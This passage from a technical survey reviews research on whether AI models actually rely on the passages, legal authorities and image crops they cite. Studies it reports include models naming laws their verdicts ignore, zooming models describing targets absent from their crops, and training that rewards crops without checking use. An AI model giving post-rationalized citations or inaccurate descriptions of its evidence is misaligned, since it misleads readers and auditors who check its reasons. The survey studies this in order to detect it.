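The researchers explain the result by saying that a post-rationalized citation agrees with its claim. That is true in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain this result, because the altered passages no longer contained the date the model gave from memory. A good checker should have detected the conflict. The entailment models apparently didn't, which is a separate reason to be careful with them when a claim depends on a number.

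Comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the disputed value with and without the documents gave a better signal. But even among the claims this method rated most suspicious, at most 45% came from memory. The method mainly detected whether the model could produce the fact from memory, and a model that can do so may still take the fact from the documents.

Another test is to remove a passage and ask again. Like the hiding method used to build CiteVQA, this misses passages whose facts the model can get elsewhere, including from memory. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) shows a different problem. A small model was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and it correctly cited the two documents that established the answer. The researchers then removed the ten retrieved documents one at a time and concluded that one of the cited documents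 had little influence, while seven uncited ones affected the output.

This is a single example, and the measure was crude. It counted changes in wording, and the average change was 0.97 out of 1, so the new answers shared almost no words with the original whichever document was missing. That could easily happen because the model phrases its answer differently each time. A removal test should check whether the claim changed, and should also repeat the original question with no document removed to see how much the answer varies anyway.

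For now, the most dependable approach is to change facts slightly in a sample of the system's own documents and rerun the questions.

### Does the reader need to know?

A doctor who only wants to confirm a dose may just need a source that supports it, even if the model didn't rely on that source. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish sources that support an answer from sources that helped produce it, and argue that question answering and fact checking need only the first kind. Finding the cause of a model's errors, or checking whether it has memorized a text, requires both. Their second kind refers to training documents, not passages the model reads while answering, but the same division of purposes makes sense for those passages too.

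Wallat and colleagues disagree, arguing that documents in law and medicine are often too complex for a simple check of support, so users need to know that the model really used them. This argument has some merit, but knowing that a model relied on a document is a weak substitute for checking whether the document supports the claim, because a model can depend entirely on a document and still misread it.

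Abbas and colleagues go further and say that a passage lacks "confirmatory power" if it agrees with a claim the model didn't base on it. That seems wrong for a reader who checks the source. The label is good evidence for the dose because of who wrote it and how, regardless of how the model reached its answer.

Reliance matters more when the reader can't check everything. A model that answers from memory and then looks for a passage that agrees may pass over sources that disagree, and a doctor who reads only the cited line won't notice. If a hospital checks 50 answers out of 10,000 and the model gave those 50 from memory, the hospital learns that the model's memory matched the documents on those points, but learns little about how the model will handle a label that changes next month.

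Whether the model relied on the passage it cites matters most when someone uses the citation to judge the model's reasons. If a model reviews a legal complaint and cites a particular law as the basis for its verdict, an auditor can confirm that the law exists and fits the case and still not know whether the model applied it.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested whether models relied on the law they cited by keeping the facts of a case the same and changing the law. The researchers told seven open models to explain their verdicts and name the legal authority they relied on. In one task, the models judged whether a government had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The researchers then asked about Article 3, which prohibits torture.

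The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of answers across all the tasks. When the researchers changed the authority in the European cases and a set of US Supreme Court cases, the verdict changed only 30.0% to 76.7% of the time, depending on the model and task. Some of those changes were probably noise, since just rewording the question about Article 8 changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts.

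An unchanged verdict isn't always a mistake, because a government might have violated both articles or neither. The clearest evidence comes from a task about confidentiality agreements, for which Sadhu and colleagues picked 12 cases where the two clauses they asked about had different correct answers. A model that applied the clauses properly would have changed its verdict every time. The models changed theirs in 50.0% to 66.7% of these cases.

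The rates were lowest on a task in which the models had to choose the correct summary of an earlier court ruling. Replacing the name of the ruling with "Doe v. Roe" changed their choice at most 21.7% of the time. The surrounding text may have contained everything they needed, and a lawyer might also have given the same answer without the name, so the low rates are less worrying than they sound.

Most tests used only 30 cases per model, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the gap between how often models name a law and how often their verdicts depend on it is large enough that an auditor should change the law and rerun the case before accepting a model's explanation of its verdict.

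## Testing whether the model relied on the image region it selects

Researchers test whether a model relies on a text passage by planting words in it or changing its facts, then asking the question again. They can test whether a model relies on an image region in a similar way, by changing what it sees when it zooms in.

Vision-language models tend to lose small details when they first take in a large image. Suppose the doctor photographs a whole pharmacy shelf and asks for the dose limit printed on the Belderol packet in the corner. A model with a zoom tool can take a closer look:

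1. The model writes some reasoning and the coordinates of a rectangle around the packet.
2. A program cuts that rectangle out of the original photograph, enlarges it and adds it to the model's input. This enlarged piece is called a crop.
3. The model continues with both the crop and the full photograph in its input. It either asks for another crop or answers.

OpenAI popularised this method in 2025 with its o3 model, under the name "thinking with images".

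A reader can look at a crop to see what the model received before answering, but the crop doesn't show that the model used it, even though the model usually comments on it. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked DeepEyes, an open model trained to zoom, what a glove in a photograph was made of. DeepEyes suggested rubber and said it would zoom in to confirm. The researchers sent back an image of random noise instead of the crop. DeepEyes then described the glove as smooth and pliable, and answered rubber.

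### Changing the text or the crop

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (October 2025), Liu, Pan and colleagues tested DeepEyes and a similar model, Pixel-Reasoner, by altering either their written reasoning or their image crops. They had GPT-4o insert one mistake into the text, such as the wrong colour for an object, or swapped each crop for one from the wrong place, with an overlap score below 0.1. In each case, they left the other part unchanged and measured how far accuracy fell.

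They used V*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs, and HR-Bench, which has even larger images. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and benchmark | Mistake in the text | Wrong crop |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, V* | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 4K | −13.25 | −0.75 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 8K | −9.00 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, V* | −8.20 | −1.64 |
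| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 4K | −4.51 | −0.14 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 8K | −3.16 | −0.55 |

None of the changes in the last column is statistically significant. For DeepEyes on V*, the wrong crops cost two questions out of 191.

The comparison between text and image isn't quite fair, because the inserted mistake always favoured one of the wrong options, while a crop from the wrong place usually favours none of them. A fairer test might have used crops that seemed to show a wrong answer. But even without the comparison, the wrong crops had a strikingly small effect, as did replacing the crop with random noise or masking only the target inside it.

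Many of the original crops were poor evidence anyway. GPT-4o could answer 59.4% of the V* questions from DeepEyes's crops alone, while DeepEyes had answered 89.0% correctly. The gap was widest for questions about the relative position of two objects, where DeepEyes got 86.8% right but its crops were enough for GPT-4o in only 19.4% of cases. The crops covered less than 1% of the image on average, which is often too little to show both objects, so a reader usually could not check those answers from the crops alone.

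### Rewarding crops that are enough on their own

Liu and colleagues blame the way such models are trained, which rewards them for including crops without checking what the crops show. Their remedy adds a term to the reward:

reward = accuracy + format + 0.5 × sufficiency × compactness

Sufficiency is 1 if a separate model can answer the question from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. Compactness is the average crop size across a group of answers to the same question, divided by the crop size in this answer, up to a maximum of 2. If the crops are sufficient and half the average size, the extra term is 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1. If the crops are insufficient, the term is 0 however small they are.

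Compactness was essential. Without it, the model learned to select the entire image as its crop, usually twice per question, which earned the sufficiency reward but gave the reader no indication of where to look.

With the full reward, the crops were sufficient for 75.9% of V* questions and covered about 4% of the image on average. But swapping in wrong crops still lowered accuracy by only 3.66 points, or seven questions. On the two HR-Bench sets, the drops were 0.63 and 1.66 points, neither statistically significant.

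The remedy therefore helped the reader much more than it increased the model's reliance on its crops. This makes sense because the reward depends on whether another model can answer from the crop. The model being trained can earn the reward by finding a good crop, even if it then answers from the full image.

### Six models with random crops

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published a broader audit that tested six open models in three ways, using five benchmarks. They first compared each model's accuracy with and without the zoom tool. The tool helped Mini-o3 most, raising its accuracy by 21.3 points on the VisualProbe benchmark. But in 10 of the 30 comparisons, it made no difference or lowered accuracy.

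This comparison can't show whether the crops caused any improvement, because the instructions also changed. The researchers therefore kept the tool but replaced every crop with one of the same shape from a random place in the image. The model could respond by asking for another crop, but that crop would be random too. Each run stopped after 12 calls to the tool, and any run without an answer counted as wrong.

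In another control, they told three of the models to answer as soon as they reached the limit. The table shows accuracy on V* in each condition and the share of runs with random crops that hit the limit.

| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Hit the limit | Random crops, forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0% | – |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0% | – |
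| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0% | – |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 84.8% | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 59.2% | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 50.3% | 69.6 |

DeepEyes used one crop per question and did just as well when it received a random crop instead of the one it selected. Thyme's score also barely changed, but it used the tool on only about one question in ten, so the test provides little evidence about how it uses crops.

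Mini-o3, by contrast, treated a crop that didn't show the glove as a sign that it had picked the wrong place, and tried again. Its average number of calls per question rose from 2.1 to 9.1, and its accuracy fell from 87.8% to 23.6%.

Much of the fall for the Qwen models came from runs that ended without an answer. Forcing an answer recovered 42.6 of the 60.7 points lost by Qwen3-VL-8B and 31.4 of the 48.2 lost by Qwen3-VL-4B, but only 13.0 of the 64.2 lost by Mini-o3.

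Wang and colleagues see the remaining gap as a sign that the models had lost useful evidence, though they allow that the models' reactions to the bad crops may contribute. The scores without the tool suggest that these reactions matter more. Mini-o3 gets 82.3% of the questions right with no crops, only 5.5 points below its score with real ones. Missing evidence alone can hardly explain why it scored 36.6% when it was given random crops and forced to answer. More likely, a dozen irrelevant images and the model's own notes about failing to find the target led it to wrong answers.

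Qwen3-VL-8B's results with black images suggest the same thing. It scored 61.8% when every crop was solid black but only 30.4% with random crops, although a black image contains less information. In the glove example, it treated the black image as a technical fault and answered from the original photograph.

The big drops show that Mini-o3 and the Qwen models are influenced by what the tool returns, but they don't show how much a good crop contributes to the answer.

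### Evidence gain

To measure that contribution, Wang and colleagues replaced one crop at a time and looked at the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. They call the correct option's lead over the strongest wrong option the probability gap:

gap = P(correct option) − P(strongest wrong option)

It runs from −1 to 1. The researchers measured it before the model asked for a crop, after the real crop arrived, and after a random crop arrived instead. The model's text and request were identical in both versions. The evidence gain is how much more the gap rises with the real crop:

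evidence gain = (gap after real crop − gap before) − (gap after random crop − gap before)

For DeepEyes on V*, the gap rose by an average of 0.412 with the real crop and 0.359 with a random one, so the evidence gain is 0.412 − 0.359 = 0.053. The random crop produced about 87% of the rise, so most of the rise came from the act of zooming rather than from what the crop showed. Perhaps zooming makes the model more confident in its first guess, as in the glove example.

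| | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise with the real crop | 0.412 | 0.113 | 0.200 |
| Rise with a random crop | 0.359 | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| Evidence gain | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.198 |
| Calls with almost no gain or loss (below 0.01) | 81% | 29% | 56% |
| Calls made when the gap was already above 0.95 | 37% | 21% | 64% |
| Evidence gain in the remaining calls | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.55 |

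DeepEyes and Mini-o3 have almost the same average evidence gain, even though random crops affected them very differently. However, 81% of DeepEyes's calls made practically no difference, compared with 29% of Mini-o3's. Mini-o3's crops often mattered, but some made the correct answer less likely, and its later crops tended to help less than its first. An auditor should therefore look at the distribution of gains as well as the average.

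The measure is limited because it records the model's preference at one moment, without letting the model finish reasoning. It also works best for multiple-choice questions. The researchers tried a version for open questions and found similar patterns, but the results were much noisier.

### When the model could answer without the crop

A low evidence gain doesn't prove that the model ignored the crop. The full image stays in its input, so the model may already have read the detail there. The model may also have been nearly certain of the right answer before it zoomed, which leaves little room for the gap to rise.

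Certainty explains most of Qwen3-VL-8B's low-gain calls. In 64% of its calls, the gap was already above 0.95, and the crop added almost nothing. In the rest, the average evidence gain was 0.55, so the crop mattered a lot when the model was unsure. Certainty doesn't explain DeepEyes's low-gain calls in the same way, since 73.5% of the calls it made when it was less certain still had almost no evidence gain.

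Wang and colleagues group both kinds of run as "calling without looking", which covers 72.8% of DeepEyes's runs on V* and 70.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's. Qwen3-VL-8B often crops the image when it doesn't need to, but it usually reacts when the crop is wrong. DeepEyes mostly doesn't react, and this difference matters to someone relying on the crops.

The researchers also found that nearly all of Qwen3-VL-8B's improvement from the tool came from the 20.9% of runs in which it used its crops well. Some of this follows from how they defined the groups. They put runs that start with the model nearly certain of the right answer in the "calling without looking" group, and a crop can do little to improve those runs.

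Training seems to make crops less necessary. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed two models as they learned to zoom. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers took the tool away. Training also did more to stop zooming from spoiling right answers than to help it correct wrong ones.

Many benchmark questions don't require a close look at the image. Lan, Walter and colleagues tested seven open models in *Seeing without Looking* (May 2026), with questions such as whether a photograph contains a baseball glove. In one test, on four of the models, they discarded 75% of the pieces into which the encoder had divided the image. Two models lost only about three points of accuracy, and the other two showed no steady decline. The remaining pieces may still carry traces of the discarded ones, because the encoder mixes information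 between pieces.

The researchers then edited the photographs, which avoids that problem. When they blacked out the object in photographs that contained it, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered that the object was present in 90% of cases, compared with 96% before the edit. The black patch had the object's shape, which may explain some of those answers. When the researchers blacked out a whole rectangle around the object, the figure fell to 74%. They also replaced the object with something unrelated, and six models still answered that the original object was present in 27% to 63% of cases.

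Without the image, the models' accuracy fell close to chance, so they do use it. But a general impression of the scene is often enough to answer a question. For example, a model may report a glove in a picture of a baseball field without locating one.

Lan and colleagues also found that the models became less confident when the object disappeared, even if their answers stayed the same. A test that counts only changed answers, like Liu and colleagues', will therefore miss some reliance on the image. The August audit avoids this problem by measuring probabilities, and it still found that DeepEyes mostly ignores its crops.

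Anyone testing a zooming model should start with questions it gets wrong without the tool. They can then change a detail in the crop but not in the full image. For the Belderol packet, the photograph would still show 20 mg, but the crop would show 10 mg. A model that answers 10 mg took the dose from the crop, and one that answers 20 mg probably took it from the photograph. The best response would point out that the crop and the photograph don't match.

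### What the model says about the crop

*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a simpler test. The researchers replaced a model's first crop with one that showed the target or one that didn't, then read what the model wrote next. They tested models including CodeV, which had been trained with a reward for zooming in on the right place, and their own model, FaithTwI.

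| Model | Claims to see a target that isn't in the crop | Denies a target that is in the crop |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTwI | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes describes the target as visible in almost every crop, so its comments don't indicate whether the target is actually there. CodeV makes the opposite mistake and usually describes the target as missing. Testing with only one kind of crop would have made one of these models look almost perfect.

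A reader can catch these errors by looking at the crop, but not by reading the model's description of it. The final answer is also little help in catching them. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) found that models can reach the right answer after describing things that aren't in the image, and that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how often it does this.

### What the training rewards

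Wang and colleagues suggest that these problems come from reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer. A correct answer earns the same reward whether or not the model used its crop, so training doesn't favor using it. They call this a hypothesis because they didn't train otherwise identical models with different rewards.

Another team's experiment supports part of this. In *From Illusion to Intention*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with different rewards while developing a method called visual rationale learning (ViRL). When they rewarded the model only for its answers, it almost completely stopped zooming but still got 87.6% of V* questions right. When they also rewarded it for zooming, it zoomed more often but no more accurately.

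This suggests that models tend to stop cropping when training rewards only their answers. Useless crops become common when training also rewards zooming without checking which region the model selects. That fits the explanation Liu and colleagues gave for DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner.

ViRL rewards the model for zooming in on the correct region of an image. A program scores how much each crop overlaps with that region and gives a positive reward if the score is above a threshold and a negative reward otherwise. ViRL also adds a bonus for closer matches and a penalty for too many crops. Within a run that reaches the right answer, good crops get more of the credit than bad ones.

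The threshold was hard to set. At 0.5, the model failed so often early in training that it stopped zooming. At 0.2, it learned to crop imprecisely. The researchers therefore started with a low threshold and raised it as the model improved. On V*, the share of zooms that captured the right evidence rose from 28.2% before training to 87.3%, and the model made about one crop per question.

Those crops should be much more useful to a reader. But the reward still depends on which region the model selects, not on whether it uses what the region shows. CodeV's training also rewarded zooming in on the right region, yet the model then reported not seeing most of the targets in view.

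Zhao and colleagues blame the training questions. If a model can answer from the full image, it can ignore the crop and still earn the reward. They repeated DeepEyes's training and measured the model at several points. Its accuracy on V* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while the share of wrong crops in which it claimed to see the target rose from 51.7% to 100%.

To train FaithTwI, they therefore wrote questions about small details and kept checking which ones the model could already answer from the full image. They trained on a question only if supplying the correct crop made the current model more accurate. They also hid the target in some images, so that the right response was to say the question couldn't be answered.

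In 94.5% of cases, FaithTwI correctly recognised whether the target was in the crop. Choosing the questions this way seems to have contributed little, since the figure was still 91.9% without the selection and a related reward for answering directly when possible. The new questions may have helped by being harder to answer from the full image, but the researchers didn't report this test for a model trained on other questions.

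A short round of imitation training made a much bigger difference. Before reinforcement learning, FaithTwI learned from about 1,000 worked examples, some of which showed a model zooming in on the wrong place, noticing the mistake and trying again. When the researchers skipped this step, recognition fell to 51.9%, and the model reported the target in 96.3% of the crops that didn't contain it. Developers who want honest comments on crops should probably include examples where the right comment is that the target isn't there.

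All the zooming models in these studies are open and fairly small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may behave differently. Outsiders can replace a commercial model's crops only if they control the zoom tool, and they can't calculate its evidence gain without the probabilities it assigns to its answers. If a company runs the tool itself and shows only the finished crops, it would have to run these tests or give auditors access.

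## Judging whether the requirement makes answers more accurate

A model can rely on its evidence and still misread it, so tests of reliance don't tell us whether pointing makes answers more accurate. Researchers have approached that question through four kinds of comparison, which are easy to confuse:

- Give a model the same documents twice, and tell it to cite them only once. If nothing else changes, any difference in accuracy comes from the duty to cite.
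- Train two copies of a model, one with region labels and one without. This measures the effect of the training, even if the finished model never points to anything.
- Have a model answer with correct regions, random regions or none. This measures how much a region helps a model that has already received it.
- Compare many models to see whether the ones that point well also answer well. This can't show that pointing improves answers, because a stronger model may simply do both better.

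### The same documents, with and without citations

Requiring a model to cite evidence can make it decline more questions. The share of its answers that are right may then rise while the number of right answers falls, as with GopherCite. A fair comparison therefore has to count refusals and omitted facts separately.

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) compares two prompts that both told the model to answer using only the search results supplied, one of which also told it to cite them. Answers were more correct and more fluent without the instruction to cite, but when a separate method traced those answers back to the search results, the passages it found supported them less well. The instruction seems to have kept the model's answers closer to the search results but made them somewhat less correct.

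*OmniTrace* also reports that asking one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, for a citation after every sentence lowered its accuracy on questions about videos. Of 120 answers about audio that gave a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions, so the model seems to have given some citations only to meet the requirement.

Training a model to cite can also make its answers less accurate. In *C²-Cite* (2026), a model trained on answers with citations gave less accurate answers than one trained on the same data without them. The paper suggests that the citation markers draw the model's attention away from the content, and reports that linking each marker to its context prevents most of this loss of accuracy.

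Yeginbergen and colleagues ran a broader comparison, and its results appear to favour citing. The table shows scores without citations, with a prompt asking for them, and with the two methods that enforce exact quotations. For yes-or-no questions, the score is F1 averaged over the two answers. The other scores measure how closely the wording matches a reference answer.

| Questions | No citations | Prompt only | Repaired | Constrained |
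|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, facts | 12.5 | 26.7 | 15.3 | 12.5 |
| BioASQ, yes or no | 38.6 | 81.8 | 69.5 | 63.9 |
| BioASQ, facts | 36.7 | 42.2 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| BioASQ, lists | 30.7 | 41.8 | 48.1 | 46.2 |
| BioASQ, summaries | 27.0 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 39.9 |
| ExpertQA, yes or no | 49.0 | 60.7 | 48.4 | 38.5 |
| ExpertQA, lists | 17.3 | 17.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| ExpertQA, summaries | 17.5 | 17.6 | 17.3 | 16.6 |

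I put little weight on the first column. A model that answered "yes" to everything would score about 38.6 if nearly two-thirds of the correct answers were "yes", so something other than missing citations may have gone wrong in that run. It's also unclear from the run's description whether the model had the same documents. A model that has to quote a biomedical abstract will probably borrow its wording, which can increase the overlap with a reference answer without making the model's answer more accurate.

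Comparing the prompt with the enforced methods is more informative. On BioASQ, enforcement raised scores on questions asking for facts or lists but lowered them by 12 to 22 points on yes-or-no questions. Enforcement seems to have made the yes-or-no answers less accurate. Yeginbergen and colleagues dismiss the prompt's lead on these questions as an artefact because the models often left out their citations, but omitting a citation doesn't make a wrong answer correct. Refusals could account for part of the yes-or-no drop and probably account for much of the drop on ASQA, where the enforced methods often returned a message that the model could not answer.

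### When the prompt already contains a citation

A related experiment tests how models react to citations that someone else supplies. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, introduced AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts. Each presents a true or false claim with a real or invented citation, for example by opening with "According to" and the name of a source. The citation gives only an author, a journal or other venue, and a year, so the model has no document to read. A judge model then marked whether each reply was factually wrong.

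Adding an invented citation to a true claim raised the error rate of all seven models, by 3.2 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a real citation raised it for six of the seven. When the claim was false, an invented citation lowered the error rate by 6.5 to 13.9 points for Llama, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, but raised it by up to 4.6 points for two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini.

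The three models that did better on false claims also declined the most on true ones. This suggests that an unfamiliar citation made them more likely to question any claim, true or false. Some of that questioning may have been reasonable. If a model replies that it can't find the source, a judge that can only answer "hallucination" or "no hallucination" may count this as denying the fact.

Khurana and colleagues report that Gemma 3 4B made errors on 42.2% of false claims with no citation and on 24.1% of true claims with an invented citation. This contradicts their statement that the second condition was the worst for every model.

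AuthorityBench is more relevant to systems in which one model passes a cited report to another, since it doesn't measure what happens when a model has to cite its own sources. The second model may judge a claim differently because a reference is attached, so it should receive the quoted evidence as well as the author and year.

### Training with and without region labels

*Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2024) was the first careful test for images. Earlier papers had reported that models trained to locate objects invented fewer of them. Geigle and colleagues objected that most of the tests in those papers used COCO, a collection of photographs that many of the models had already seen in training. They also objected that the tests used yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a dog in the image?", which may not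 predict what a model invents when it describes a picture freely.

Researchers trained otherwise identical models with and without two location tasks: matching descriptions to regions of a picture, and writing captions with coordinates beside each object. The models then wrote ordinary captions for pictures from COCO and from Objects365, a collection they hadn't trained on. The table shows the percentage of objects mentioned in these captions that weren't in the picture.

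| Model | COCO, no region training | COCO, both tasks | Objects365, no region training | Objects365, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 3.8 | 3.6 | 14.5 | 12.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.3 | 3.7 | 13.0 | 12.3 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7 | 3.6 | 12.4 | 12.6 |
| Vicuna 7B, different image connector | 4.7 | 5.2 | 15.8 | 16.7 |

The training made little difference, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. The models did learn to locate things. Adding the caption task raised Vicuna's rate of correct regions on one standard test from 61.9% to 73.7%, but it had no consistent effect on how often Vicuna invented objects. The much higher error rates on Objects365 also support the complaint about COCO, although Objects365 has more object categories, which gives a model more ways to be wrong.

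Results were less clear for yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. In one set of Objects365 questions, training Llama-3 to match descriptions to regions raised its accuracy from 65.6% to 71.7% when the absent objects were ones that often appear alongside those in the picture. When the absent objects were chosen at random, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 76.1%. We would expect this pattern if the model had simply become more likely to answer "no", because it would then reject more of the plausible absent objects but also miss more of the objects that are there.

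Geigle and colleagues also made the trained models give coordinates while writing captions, which is closer to an evidence requirement. On Objects365, this lowered the share of invented objects for all eight trained models, but by no more than 2.4 percentage points. The share of real objects that the captions covered also fell, by 2.0 to 3.7 points. On COCO, the effect on invented objects was mixed, and coverage of real objects fell by 4.8 to 8.1 points.

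In one example, the model described a woman in a still-life painting and drew a box for her, though the painting contained no woman. In another, it put a box in the right place, around a rhinoceros, but labeled the animal an elephant.

These were small models with limited training, and Geigle and colleagues accept that a benefit might appear at a larger scale.

### Letting the model say that nothing is there

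Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PostAlign*, reported much larger gains. They gave LLaVA-1.5, an open model, a separate component that draws a box and an exact outline around the object in question. They also trained the model to produce a special marker when the object isn't in the image, and the component then draws nothing.

They tested these parts separately on HaloQuest, a benchmark that includes questions with false premises, such as asking the breed of a dog when the picture contains no dog. Human raters judged the answers. The percentages correct were:

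| Version | False premise | Hard to see | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pointing | 2.0 | 23.5 | 2.5 |
| Boxes and outlines | 9.9 | 33.9 | 9.9 |
| Boxes, outlines and the "not there" marker | 33.2 | 38.3 | 31.4 |

On false-premise questions, pointing added 7.9 points and the "not there" marker added another 23.3, so most of the gain came from giving the model a way to reject the question. For details that were hard to see, pointing helped more than the marker, adding 10.4 points compared with 4.4.

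The format of the pointer mattered too. When Wu and colleagues trained the smaller version of LLaVA to write box coordinates as text, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects changed by −0.6 to +1.0 points, and its score on a test of general ability fell from 62.2 to 59.2. Their full system gained 3.3 to 4.1 points on the yes-or-no questions without losing general ability.

These results are consistent with those of Geigle and colleagues. Training to write coordinates did little in either study, and PostAlign's gains come from question-answering tests rather than free descriptions. A system that rejected every question would do well on HaloQuest's false-premise questions, so anyone copying the "not there" marker should test it on objects that are present as well as ones that are absent.

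### Answering with correct, random or no regions

In *Perceive-to-Reason* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the evidence changes the model's input before it answers. The model first marks the regions of the image it needs. A program then draws them on the full image and crops out up to three of them, and the same model answers from the marked image and the crops.

They tested this on V*, the set of 191 questions about small objects in large photographs. P2R-4B is Qwen3-VL-4B after training with their method. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

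| Regions supplied | Qwen3-VL-4B | P2R-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 84.8 |
| The model's own | 89.0 | 93.2 |
| The correct ones | 90.6 | 93.7 |

P2R-4B answered 16 more questions correctly with the regions it chose than with no regions, and replacing those with the correct regions added only one more. Random regions made both models worse, so the improvement doesn't come just from looking at extra images or answering in two steps. But random regions are a harsh control because the prompt presents them as the key parts of the image, so the comparison with no regions better measures how much pointing helps.

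Much of the benefit came without training. Across V* and two sets of larger images, the two-step procedure raised the untrained model's average accuracy from 74.2% to 80.4%. Training then raised it to 85.2%. A model trained on the same questions without the region step reached 82.7%, so learning to choose regions probably accounts for about half of the gain from training.

Li and colleagues used no region labels. They alternated between the two steps and rewarded the model for choosing regions that led an unchanged copy of itself to the right answer. This encourages the model to find useful evidence, but the results depended on the training algorithm. With one variant, the model soon learned to draw only one box. Its accuracy on questions about the relative position of two objects was 85.8%, compared with 94.7% for the version that kept drawing several.

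A model can find the right region of an image and still misread it. In one case, P2R-4B zoomed in on the right clock face but read the hour hand as pointing to 12 instead of 11, and so gave the wrong time. The second step also makes each answer slower and more expensive.

### A correlation of 0.98

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SciEGQA*, report what looks like the strongest evidence that pointing to the right material makes answers more accurate. They gave models the relevant pages of scientific papers and asked them to mark the regions needed to answer each question. Across the models, the average overlap between the marked regions and the correct ones had a correlation of 0.98 with answer accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

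But the models only marked the regions, and a fixed model, Qwen3.5-27B, answered the questions. A program cut out each region and passed it to Qwen3.5-27B, which saw nothing else on the page. If the region left out the relevant row of a table, Qwen3.5-27B usually couldn't find it, and if a model produced no usable region, the answer counted as wrong. The design itself therefore makes accuracy depend heavily on how well a model points to the evidence.

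This is still a useful test of whether a region contains enough evidence for a reader. To learn whether models that point well also answer well, we need each model's own answers, which Yu and colleagues collected in a second task. For the 12 models they hadn't trained, I calculated the correlation between overlap scores and accuracy when given the full relevant pages. It is about 0.25, but leaving out the weakest model, InternVL3-38B, changes it to about −0.26. With so few models, neither figure shows a reliable relationship. Kimi-K2.5 had the second-best accuracy of the 12, answering 80.0% of the questions correctly from the full pages, but its average overlap score was only 7.2%.

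In the second task, every model also did better when given the correct regions instead of full pages, by 1.2 to 16.0 points. Qwen3.5-27B rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, but its accuracy fell to 51.3% when it received only the regions it had chosen itself. Selecting evidence helped only when the selection was good, and discarding the rest of the page made poor selections more harmful. Perceive-to-Reason avoids some of that risk by keeping the full image in the model's input.

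Correlations across products have similar problems even without a built-in link. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked six models to cite their sources for news questions. Gemini 3 Pro cited least often, in 84.7% of responses, but ranked third for accuracy at 93.7%. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of responses and was right 85.0% of the time. The rank correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31. With six models, that is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one.

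The chatbots gave fewer citations and less accurate answers in Hindi. The paper suggests that both problems may occur because the search finds too little relevant material. Making the model add more citations wouldn't fix the search.

### Where accuracy has improved

The best-supported gains in accuracy are for small details in large images, when the model can find roughly the right place and look more closely before it answers. Comparisons of zooming with direct answering showed that the gain shrinks if the model would have seen the detail anyway. Citing text usually doesn't give the model a closer look, because it has already read the passage. Any benefit would have to come from reading the passage more carefully, but in the cleanest text comparison, the answers were less correct.

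Accuracy has also improved on questions with false premises when the model was allowed to say that the evidence wasn't there. GopherCite had no such option for false premises, and on TruthfulQA it often found a real quotation to support a false answer. A prompt that demands evidence for every claim should therefore let the model write "the documents don't say", and developers should check how often it writes this when the documents do contain the answer.

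For text, the closest result to a gain in accuracy is the higher scores on BioASQ's fact and list questions, where the documents usually state the answer explicitly. Those scores depend on wording, so someone would need to check that the answers are correct before relying on the scores.

A developer can find out whether the requirement improves a particular system's accuracy by running the same questions and documents through three prompts: one that asks only for an answer, one that also asks for evidence, and one that instead adds an irrelevant task requiring as much work, such as writing a short title for every sentence. If accuracy falls equally with the titles and the evidence, the extra formatting is probably the cause, and a separate step could add the citations after the answer. That would protect accuracy, but the citations would then be post-rationalized, meaning chosen to support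 an answer already written. The test also needs many questions, because a three-point difference on 200 questions is only six answers.

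## Guarding against invented and padded evidence

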